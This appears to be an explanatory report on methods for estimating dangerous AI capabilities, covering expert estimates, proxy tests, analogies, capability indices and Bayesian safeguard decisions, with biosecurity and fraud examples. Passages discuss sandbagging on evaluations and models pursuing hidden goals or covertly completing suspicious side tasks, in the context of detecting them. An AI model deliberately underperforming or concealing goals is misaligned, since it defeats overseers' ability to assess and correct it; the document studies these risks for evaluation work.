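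*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study for SecureBio and RAND, attributes more of the failure to the models. It used the participants' conversations and notebooks to reexamine the DNA assembly task. Only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent. The original analysis counted all 56 people who had requested the right materials, which gave a rate of 21 percent and suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. The 29 may have been more skilled than the others, in which case 41 percent would be too high for novices in general.

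Many of the wrong choices followed bad advice from the models, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial could find more uplift even if novices' manual skills were no better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn more generally, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience as a barrier.

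The results also provide little evidence about skilled users. OpenAI, working with a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 suggest changes to a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, which made the procedure 79 times more efficient. A trial of unaided novices would not have revealed that ability. The trial also left out some of what a novice attacker would have to do. Participants were given the materials and equipment and did not have to combine the tasks into one project, so their success rates may be higher than those in a real attempt.

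Even a large effect in the laboratory would not increase harm proportionally. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. It also remains unclear how well benchmark scores predict laboratory ability. In October 2026, UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announced a project to examine this. For now, a high score on a written biology test is a good reason to run a more realistic test, even though it is a poor predictor of the result.

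### Getting a model to show its best performance

A low score on a proxy can also mean that the testers used the model badly. Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform its best through prompts, tools, training or more computing time. Missing tools alone can lower a score substantially. On a 2024 test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of one type. Researchers on another project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organizes its work. It exploited 71 percent of those flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

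Hints can reveal knowledge that a model does not use on its own. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best models met only about 41 percent of the scoring criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Whether an assessor should count performance with hints depends on the threat model, because an expert attacker could supply them, while a novice might not know what to ask.

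People's skill at using models also affects trial results. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could have examined pictures of their experiments. In the written study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices who used them, which suggests that the novices were getting less help than the models could give. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and the two together, to separate the model's ability from the users' skill. For the fraud model, the test of the model alone matters most, because the criminal does nothing after starting it.

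Models may also score below their actual ability because they refuse tasks or deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum recommends getting around refusals by testing versions that rarely refuse and may have had extra training in the ability of concern. Sandbagging is harder to detect than refusal because the model appears to attempt the task. An unexpectedly low score compared with earlier models or similar tasks is a reason to investigate, though the cause may be a fault in the test.

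However much they test, assessors cannot be sure they have found the best possible prompt or set of tools. The Forum suggests matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. Assessors should separate problems that are easy to fix, such as a poor prompt or a broken tool, from limits that would probably stop an attacker too.

### Whether tests can rule a capability out

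Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. If testers fail to elicit an ability, someone else may still succeed later with more training or better scaffolding. Models may also pick up missing skills from information they read during a task, so a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task could still learn enough to complete it.

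Running more attempts does not solve this problem. If the fraud model failed all 100 simulated attempts, the developer could conclude with 95 percent confidence that its success rate was below about 3 percent. But that limit applies only to the prompts and tools in the test, and the jump from 5 to 71 percent shows how much a new set-up can change a result.

The usual reply is that a developer worried about misuse only has to get more out of the model than attackers can, not find its absolute limit. Unlike attackers, the developer can test versions without safety training and fine-tune them (train them further on examples of the task). Fine-tuning also makes sandbagging harder, because training on correct solutions can bring out an ability that the model is hiding. The developer can then add a safety margin to allow for improvements in technique after release.

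Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this in principle. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not well-funded states, and that this advantage largely disappears if someone steals or publishes the model. They also expect current evaluations to miss important abilities. Fine-tuning requires examples, so it cannot bring out a method of attack that no human has discovered. If the concern is what a model might do on its own, outperforming human attackers is not enough, because the model may use its abilities better than evaluators can.

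Margins also have practical limits. The improvement from 5 to 71 percent was about 14-fold. To allow for another improvement that large, the fraud developer would have to raise the alarm at about 1 percent, a fourteenth of its 15 percent danger level, and almost any sign of ability would then be a reason to act. Most developers can justify a smaller margin because the original test used the model unusually poorly, but they have no general rule for choosing one.

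So the argument is correct about proof, but a decision about misuse requires only that a missed ability is unlikely enough. The developer in the fraud example could fine-tune a copy of its model on transcripts of persuasive simulated calls, connect it to good telephone and payment tools, and give an outside team as much time as a serious criminal group would spend. If the copy succeeded in fewer than five of 100 simulated attempts, the developer would have good evidence that similar groups could not yet use the model for profitable, large-scale fraud. It would know much less about what they could do with tools released a year later.

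## Reasoning from similar technologies, earlier models and trends

Before testing a new model, a developer already knows something about similar cases, such as other hazardous technologies, its own earlier models and the recent rise in benchmark scores. Reasoning from these cases takes little effort and requires no dangerous experiment. However, it can mislead, because the new model may resemble them in many ways and still differ in the one that matters for the assessment.

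### What makes an analogy a good argument

Arguing by analogy means inferring from accepted similarities between two cases that they are probably alike in some further way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), most such arguments are inductive, meaning the similarities give the conclusion some support but don't guarantee it.

In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features of an analogy into known similarities (the positive analogy), known differences (the negative analogy) and features that nobody has yet compared (the neutral analogy). In one of her examples, gas molecules move and collide like billiard balls but have no color. The comparison was useful to physicists because it gave them other properties to check.

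Suppose an assessor compares the fraud model with the AI phishing experiment in which 54 percent of recipients clicked on a link. In both cases, a model researches a stranger and writes a tailored deception. The known differences are that the fraud happens on a live telephone call and that the victim must hand over money. The assessor doesn't yet know whether a model that writes convincing messages can also recover when a victim becomes suspicious.

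Adding similarities to the list would strengthen the argument only if they helped cause the outcome. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a shared system of relations, which can hold between things that look nothing alike. People clicked on the phishing links because the messages were well researched and well written. The early steps of telephone fraud depend on the same qualities, so the experiment supports the estimates of 0.9 for finding targets and 0.8 for building a pretext. It gives little support to the estimate of 0.5 for the live conversation and none to the 0.3 for moving the money.

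A weak analogy can still be useful for generating ideas. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes between using an analogy to suggest that something may have a property and using it to justify believing that it does. An assessor can use human fraud gangs as a source of ideas when listing possible threats, but needs a causal link before assuming that an AI system would succeed as often as they do.

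### How regulators decide by analogy

Regulators of chemicals and medical devices already make decisions using evidence from similar products. In chemical safety, "read-across" means predicting a substance's toxicity from tests on similar substances. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, allows it when the substances are likely to have similar properties, or properties that follow a regular pattern, because of their structure. A company can point to a shared chemical group, common breakdown products or a steady change in potency across a series. The company must document its reasoning, and the prediction must cover what the missing test would have measured and be good enough for classifying the substance or assessing its risk.

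Structural similarity alone can mislead. Hexane, a solvent that has caused nerve damage in factory workers, has six carbon atoms, while its close relatives pentane and heptane have five and seven. The body converts hexane into 2,5-hexanedione, which damages nerves, but produces little or nothing comparable from the other two. A prediction of hexane's toxicity based on the average of pentane's and heptane's would therefore miss its main danger.

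The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question.

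The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip in this way in 2005, without requiring a clinical trial. Like some earlier hips, it had a metal ball that moved in a metal cup, but its cup was unusually shallow. In many patients the parts shed metal debris that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the device in 2010, after British data showed that about 13 percent of patients had needed another operation within five years. Its similarities to earlier hips, though real, did not determine how the new combination of parts would wear inside the body.

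A new medical device can reach the market by comparison with an older one, called a predicate, which may itself have reached the market the same way. Each comparison can look reasonable while small differences add up, until the newest device has little in common with the last one that anyone studied thoroughly. AI developers face the same problem if they justify each model by its resemblance to the one before.

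### Comparisons with nuclear and biological technology

People often compare AI with nuclear technology because both have civilian and military uses and could cause harm on a very large scale. The comparison supports taking precautions before a disaster happens. It also suggests detecting AI development by monitoring the materials it requires. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Training a leading AI model requires large numbers of advanced chips, which governments could monitor in a similar way. But the comparison no longer holds once training is finished, because anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

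After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories had to assess the stockpile using computer simulations and smaller experiments. They could check the simulations against detailed physical theory and results from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. AI assessors have neither a theory that predicts which abilities a given training run will produce nor a large record of dangerous tasks carried out from start to finish. The nuclear example therefore shows what substitutes for testing require, but it gives no reason to trust those now available for AI.

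Biology is a better comparison for how a hazard spreads. A pathogen can reproduce outside anyone's control, and people can copy a published model indefinitely, so preventing a release is much easier than reversing one. Detection is also difficult. The equipment for making a biological weapon is also used in medical research, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Harmful use of an AI model can likewise look like ordinary use from a distance, which is a reason for developers to monitor use on their own systems.

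Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the third level requires much stronger safeguards for models that could give meaningful help with priority threats if people had full access to them. A laboratory chooses its biosafety level from what is known about a pathogen, such as how it spreads and whether a treatment exists, but an AI developer first has to estimate the model's ability.

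Neither comparison helps with that estimate, because the similarities hold equally for weak and strong models and so cannot be evidence of what a particular model can do. Even when models could barely write a working program, training required chips and model files were just as easy to copy.

### A new model and its predecessor

A developer's previous model is usually a much closer comparison, because the two may share most of their design and training methods. Anthropic relied on this in February 2026 when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals. Its continuity argument has three parts:

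1. Many people had used Opus 4.5 and earlier models, sometimes in high-stakes work, and researchers had actively looked for hidden goals.
2. If those models had been consistently pursuing such goals, someone would probably have seen warning signs, but nobody had.
3. Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and ability that a dramatic change in its goals was unlikely, and testing would probably have caught a smaller one.

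This argument is about a model's goals, but Anthropic extended it to one ability, deception. Opus 4.5 was poor at scheming subtly when testers pushed it to scheme against them, so if Opus 4.6 was not much more capable, it was unlikely to be able to fool all of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also used Opus 4.5 to help run and score some of those tests. It trusted the scores mainly because people had reviewed them, but Opus 4.5's good record in use gave it some further assurance.

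Anthropic states that the argument does not work for every future model. It requires experience with a deployed model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable and showed no significant warning signs despite a serious search. Even then, someone could have tampered with the new model's training data. The earlier model might also have been so cautious that it never acted on its goals, in which case the absence of warning signs would prove nothing. Anthropic considers this second possibility very unlikely without an earlier, clumsier failure that would have revealed the problem.

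One result in the report weakens the extension to deception. In a targeted test, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when instructed to. The difference in this ability matters most to the argument, whatever the overall difference between the two models. Anthropic found the result concerning but judged that the model's ability was still too low to undermine its other conclusions.

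The similarity condition was harder to meet two months later with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, and that the company therefore gave the continuity argument less weight. It still gave the argument some weight because the parts of model development most relevant to alignment (whether a model's goals match its developer's intentions) had changed less. This is reasonable for goals, which depend largely on training, but less reassuring about concealment, because a much more capable model may be able to hide goals that its predecessor would have revealed.

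Anthropic was also less confident in its earlier experiments in deliberately training models to misbehave, because they used much weaker models. Those experiments had suggested that small changes to its training methods do not readily produce subtle or consistent hidden goals. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview posed a very low overall risk, but a higher one than earlier models. It warned that this assessment might not apply even to similar later models, because alignment is sensitive to the details of the final training.

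The condition about warning signs can also fail. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Anyone arguing from continuity with those models would have to explain why the incidents were not the kind of warning sign people had been looking for.

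A predecessor's success is better evidence of a new model's ability than a predecessor's failure. If the fraud model's predecessor succeeded in 8 percent of simulated attempts, the new model can probably do at least as well, but if the predecessor never succeeded, the new model might still succeed often, especially if it is much more capable. A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor on a particular task. When Anthropic tested models on building a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), Opus 4.6 passed 65.8 percent of the complex checks, while the older Opus 4.5 had passed 69.4 percent.

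### Extrapolating from a capability index

To judge whether a new model is a small or a large step beyond the last, assessors often use an index that combines many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks. A model gains more from doing well on hard benchmarks than on easy ones, and the index infers which are hard from the results of models that have taken several of them. It assumes that

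expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, a model two units above it scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best match the known scores. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

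An assessor can use the index to predict a dangerous ability by relating older models' scores to their results on a proxy task. Suppose models with index scores of 150 and 156 succeeded in 3 and 6 percent of simulated frauds, and the new model scores 162. A straight line through the two results predicts a success rate of 9 percent, while a logistic curve predicts 12 percent. If the new model's score is uncertain by plus or minus 3 points, the curve's prediction runs from 8 to 16 percent, which includes the developer's 15 percent threshold. That much uncertainty is realistic, since Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

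Predictions further ahead depend much more on the choice of curve. For a model that scores 180, the straight line predicts 18 percent and the logistic curve predicts 54 percent. Both fit the two older results perfectly, so those results give no reason to prefer either curve.

The trend in the index itself can also change. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Extrapolating at the slower rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have given a top score of about 142 two years later, about 20 points below Fable 5's score.

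Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several trends by fitting them to earlier results and checking how well they predicted later ones. Three of four measures showed clear acceleration, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. On each of these, several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so the data could not determine the exact rate of growth. The fourth measure used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

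The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models to improve. Persuasion is harder to check, so a trend in these measures may be a poor guide to telephone fraud. Epoch AI also warns that a specialized model may have a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field. An index for the relevant field, such as Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, reduces this problem, but none exists for telephone fraud.

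### Ranking models without measuring the distance between them

Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that existing scales can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. A student who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50 percent better. Each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature, but Lewis doubts that each point on an AI index represents the same increase in capability.

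Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. Lewis replies that the equal spacing comes from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

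The choice of benchmarks can also make progress appear to accelerate. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and that many focus on mathematics, programming and reasoning. Reasoning models may therefore seem to improve faster partly because more of the tests suit them. Lewis considers this explanation plausible but far from proved. He acknowledges that changing the shape of the curve would not alter the broad picture much, since models' index scores closely match their simple rank order.

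The objection matters for the continuity argument because calling two models "sufficiently similar" is a claim about how far apart they are. Anthropic described the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as moderate. On Epoch's index it was 5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate, although the releases were only ten weeks apart. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, rose from 293 minutes to 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress that led to Opus 4.5.

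The size of the next step, to Mythos Preview, is just as hard to express in one number. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the jump in index score into nearly three doublings of METR's time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87, in the two months after Opus 4.6. The conversion assumes that the two measures continue to rise together. Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index partly to watch for faster AI research, reported large error bars for Mythos Preview because few benchmarks were hard enough. Its results on individual tests give a mixed picture:

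| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a model-training program | 16.5 times | 34 times | 51.9 times |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Complex checks passed by a new compiler | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

On the first test, the two steps are almost equal when measured as differences between results, but the second is smaller when measured as a ratio. On the other three tests, all or most of the progress came with Mythos Preview. An assessor could call the step to Mythos Preview ordinary or exceptional, depending on the test and how they measure it.

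Lewis suggests replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones wherever possible. An index is still useful for ranking models and for short-range predictions about a task that older models have attempted. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change the curve an assessor fits to those results, but would hardly affect predictions within their range. The fraud developer could use the index to choose several earlier models of different strengths and run them on the same simulated calls. It could then see how much each step in general capability added to success at fraud, and whether the latest step added the most.

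## Weighing mixed evidence and deciding under uncertainty

Expert estimates, proxy tasks and analogies often support different conclusions. A developer then needs a way to combine them into one probability and a rule for deciding whether that probability is high enough to justify safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a model without proof that it was dangerous, and people still disagree about how much proof such decisions should require.

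### How the three methods compare

| | Expert elicitation | Proxy tasks | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | People who know the threat and the technology, and precise questions | A safe task with the same obstacles as the dangerous one, and skilled testers | A well-documented earlier case and a causal link to the new one |
| Time and cost | Up to several months and tens of thousands of dollars | From hours for an automated test to more than a year and $1.9 million for the laboratory trial | Hours or days, at little cost |
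| Typical error | Experts share a mistaken belief, as when forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory | Written tests overstate practical help, while poor prompts or tools understate ability | The cases differ in the one respect that matters |
| Ease of outside checking | Outsiders can check the procedure but rarely the estimates | Outsiders can repeat the test if they have the model and the tasks | Outsiders can check the facts but may dispute their relevance |
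| Best use | Steps that nobody can safely test, and choosing what to test | Necessary steps that have a close and safe equivalent | A quick first estimate, especially for a model much like its predecessor |

The methods tend to fail for different reasons, so using more than one can reveal a mistake that a single method would miss. An assessor with only a few days can start with an analogy and a short round of expert estimates, then run a proxy task if its result could change the decision.

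### Updating on a test result

Suppose the fraud developer wants safeguards in place once a model would succeed in at least 15 percent of real attempts, and calls such a model "capable." A panel of experts who know how earlier models performed puts the chance that the new model is capable at 10 percent. This is a different quantity from the earlier estimate of an 11 percent chance that a single attempt succeeds.

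The developer then runs a proxy test, such as a set of simulated calls. The test is positive for 90 percent of capable models and 30 percent of others (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be capable, and 90 of those would test positive. Of the 900 others, 270 would test positive. Capable models would therefore account for 90 of the 360 positive results, so a positive result raises the probability that this model is capable from 10 to 25 percent. Of the 640 models that would test negative, 10 would be capable, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 1.6 percent.

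Bayes' rule gives the same answers more quickly:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if capable ÷ chance of the result if not)

A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. A positive result is three times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one (0.9 ÷ 0.3), so the odds become 1 to 3, or 25 percent. A negative result is one-seventh as likely from a capable model (0.1 ÷ 0.7), so the odds become 1 to 63, or about 1.6 percent. The negative result is stronger evidence because the test rarely misses a capable model but often raises a false alarm.

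The developer can add an analogy in the same way. Suppose it learns that a rival's similar model has carried out a real telephone fraud, and it judges this news twice as likely if its own model is capable than if it is not. After a positive test, the news would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, raising the probability from 25 to 40 percent. But if the experts already knew about the rival's model when they gave their 10 percent, that estimate includes the news and the probability should stay at 25 percent.

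### Counting the same evidence twice

A similar mistake occurs when the experts who gave the estimate also designed the proxy test. Suppose they all believe a persuasive voice is the main obstacle to fraud. They rate the model as fairly dangerous because it speaks well, and they design a test that mostly rewards speaking well. If they are wrong about the obstacle, the estimate and the test result are both wrong for the same reason, so the positive result adds little evidence to what the experts already thought.

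To update correctly, the developer needs to estimate how often harmless models that these experts rated the same way would test positive. If that rate is 60 percent instead of 30, a capable model is only 1.5 times as likely to test positive as a harmless one, and the probability that this model is capable rises to 14 percent instead of 25. If the experts' opinion guarantees a positive result, the probability stays at 10 percent.

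Repeating a test has the same problem. Two positive results from independent tests of this quality would raise the probability to 50 percent, but a second test that always agreed with the first would add nothing. In the kind of Bayesian network that Jackson and colleagues recommend, an assessor can show the overlap by drawing arrows from the shared assumption to both pieces of evidence.

### When to add safeguards

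If the developer adds safeguards, it pays for them whether or not the model is capable. If it doesn't, it pays nothing when the model is harmless and suffers the loss when the model is capable. Its expected cost without safeguards is therefore the probability that the model is capable multiplied by the loss. It should act when

probability × avoidable loss > cost of safeguards

or, equivalently, when the probability is greater than the cost divided by the avoidable loss. If safeguards cost 1 and the loss is 5, in millions of dollars, the cutoff is 20 percent. The experts' 10 percent is too low to justify safeguards, but the 25 percent after a positive test is high enough, so the test changes the decision.

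Three out of four models that the developer restricted at a 25 percent chance of being dangerous would turn out to be harmless. The restrictions would still be worthwhile on average, because each causes a loss of 1 and prevents an expected loss of 1.25. Finding out later that a restricted model was harmless therefore does not show that restricting it was a mistake.

The developer can use the same figures to work out what the test is worth. Without the test, it would leave safeguards off, at an expected cost of 0.10 × $5 million = $500,000. With the test, there is a 36 percent chance of a positive result, which would lead the developer to spend $1 million on safeguards, and a 1 percent chance that a capable model tests negative, which would cost $5 million. The expected cost is then $360,000 + $50,000 = $410,000, so the developer should pay up to $90,000 for the test. A perfect test would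 be worth $400,000, because the developer would pay for safeguards only in the 10 percent of cases that need them.

A test doesn't help with this decision if no result could change it. The test designed by the same experts doesn't help, because even a positive result leaves the probability at 14 percent, below the cutoff. If the loss were 100 instead of 5, the cutoff would fall to 1 percent, and the developer should add safeguards even after a negative result. For a possible catastrophe, a negative result from a mediocre test may not justify leaving safeguards off.

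All these calculations assume that safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only part of it, the avoidable loss is smaller and the cutoff rises. At a probability of 25 percent, the fraud safeguards are worth their cost only if they prevent at least 80 percent of the loss. Safeguards also prevent less of the loss if criminals can switch to another company's model.

Real safeguards have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, a much smaller group than the public, but a calculation that assumed complete protection would have been wrong for nearly a year.

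### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began preparing after it released its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was well below the threshold but had improved on proxy tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, so that it would have time to improve them in use.

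The test results for Opus 4 were mixed. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that people with only the internet averaged 25 percent, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The measured uplift was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic considered the result too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

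Anthropic's caution was reasonable for such a small trial. The company reported a margin of plus or minus 13 points for both averages. If that margin describes the uncertainty in the averages, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, which includes both of the company's limits.

Other tests were inconclusive. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, just above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. On another it scored 0.72, in the range that called for more testing. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than its predecessor. The Virology Capabilities Test was saturated, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the human experts' average. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 found substantially more risk in some parts of the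 process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

These results were not fully independent. Staff from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the planning trial, questioned the model, wrote the 33 questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If they misjudged which steps stop attackers, the mistake could have affected all four evaluations. However, the results did not all support the same conclusion, so they reflected more than a single opinion.

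Anthropic added filters that checked what users asked and what the model answered, initially only for biological weapons. It offered rewards for reporting ways around the filters and exempted vetted users with legitimate needs. To protect the model's files from theft, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The filters blocked some harmless requests and required moderately more computing. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

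### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run programs for a user, on July 17, 2025. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this level. The company reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it.

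The tests showed only small improvements. On written questions about fixing laboratory procedures, the agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median scientist's 42 percent. On questions about virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models. SecureBio, which also tested it, found it roughly level with o3 except on tasks that required searching many sources. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. In some of SecureBio's other tests, the agent scored below o3, but it had begun answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches, so those scores may be a poor measure of its best performance.

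OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought it could considerably help people with laboratory experience, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields. Inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgment, because even a semi-experienced person could lose months of work and thousands of dollars to the agent's mistakes.

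OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and sent suspicious ones to experts for review. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not be sure that the danger was real.

### What later evidence showed

The laboratory trial with 153 novices took place that summer and used models including Opus 4 and o3. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among them. AI did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the core tasks, which at first sight suggests that both companies were too cautious.

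That finding alone should change people's minds only a little. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would still have had a 64 percent chance of finding no significant effect, compared with about 95 percent if AI made no difference. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50 to 40 percent. The trial was better at detecting a tripling of the odds, so the same calculation would lower the probability of a tripling from 50 to about 22 percent. The AI group actually had slightly fewer successes, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect than the lack of significance alone.

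There was also some evidence that AI helped. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 62.5 percent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. Because this was one of several comparisons, chance is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a single planned test. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

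*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, describes the wider evidence as mixed. Early studies found that GPT-4 and other models gave little or no significant benefit in planning an attack, but novices in the written study by Zhang and colleagues became much more accurate. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, and OpenAI's seven experts had reached a similar view. A trial limited to novices could not test this.

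According to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said in 2026 that Opus 4 had been "well below" the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The 2025 decision concerned whether the model could help people with basic training, so this statement does not settle that question.

The later evidence therefore makes it less likely that mid-2025 models gave novices a very large benefit, but it does not establish whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent had crossed its threshold. Both decisions are easy to defend under the cost rule if they guarded against a possible major epidemic and resulted in some extra computing and blocked requests.

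### Who should have to prove what

Supporters of early action argue that waiting for evidence amounts to choosing not to act. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. A company that waited for them would have left the model without the extra protections for those nine months. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praises OpenAI's decision for this reason and recommends it as an example to other developers.

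Requiring statistically significant evidence also means that a developer that tests badly is more likely to get a reassuring answer, because a small trial will probably find no significant effect even when a model is dangerous. For example, the AI developer Reflection ran a small trial to see whether its model Beam helped novices plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant and contained a significant outlier, but concluded that neither model offered material uplift. The trial was too weak to support that conclusion. Even if the two models did perform equally well, both could have been very helpful.

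Critics of early action reply that vague thresholds do harm and let companies decide what counts as danger after seeing the results. Blocked requests can slow legitimate research, and Anthropic says some wrongly blocked requests are inevitable. Anthropic's handling of the planning trial shows how much discretion a company keeps. It set 2.8 as the highest acceptable uplift, measured 2.53 and added protections anyway. That was the more careful choice, but a company under commercial pressure could as easily explain away a result just above its limit.

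A provisional decision can also make a company's obligations unclear. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused Anthropic of changing an earlier commitment. One commenter asked whether the company had technically kept its word, because it had only treated Opus 4 as if the model had reached the threshold. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports the company's view that its policy gives it a financial reason to finish safeguards in time, but the policy also gives it a financial reason to decide that a model doesn't need them.

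Evaluators can set a clear standard of proof in advance, which makes it harder for a company to reinterpret an unwelcome result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon that counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter. Non-experts planned attacks with and without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used it. Some plans made with the model contained expert-quality instructions, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

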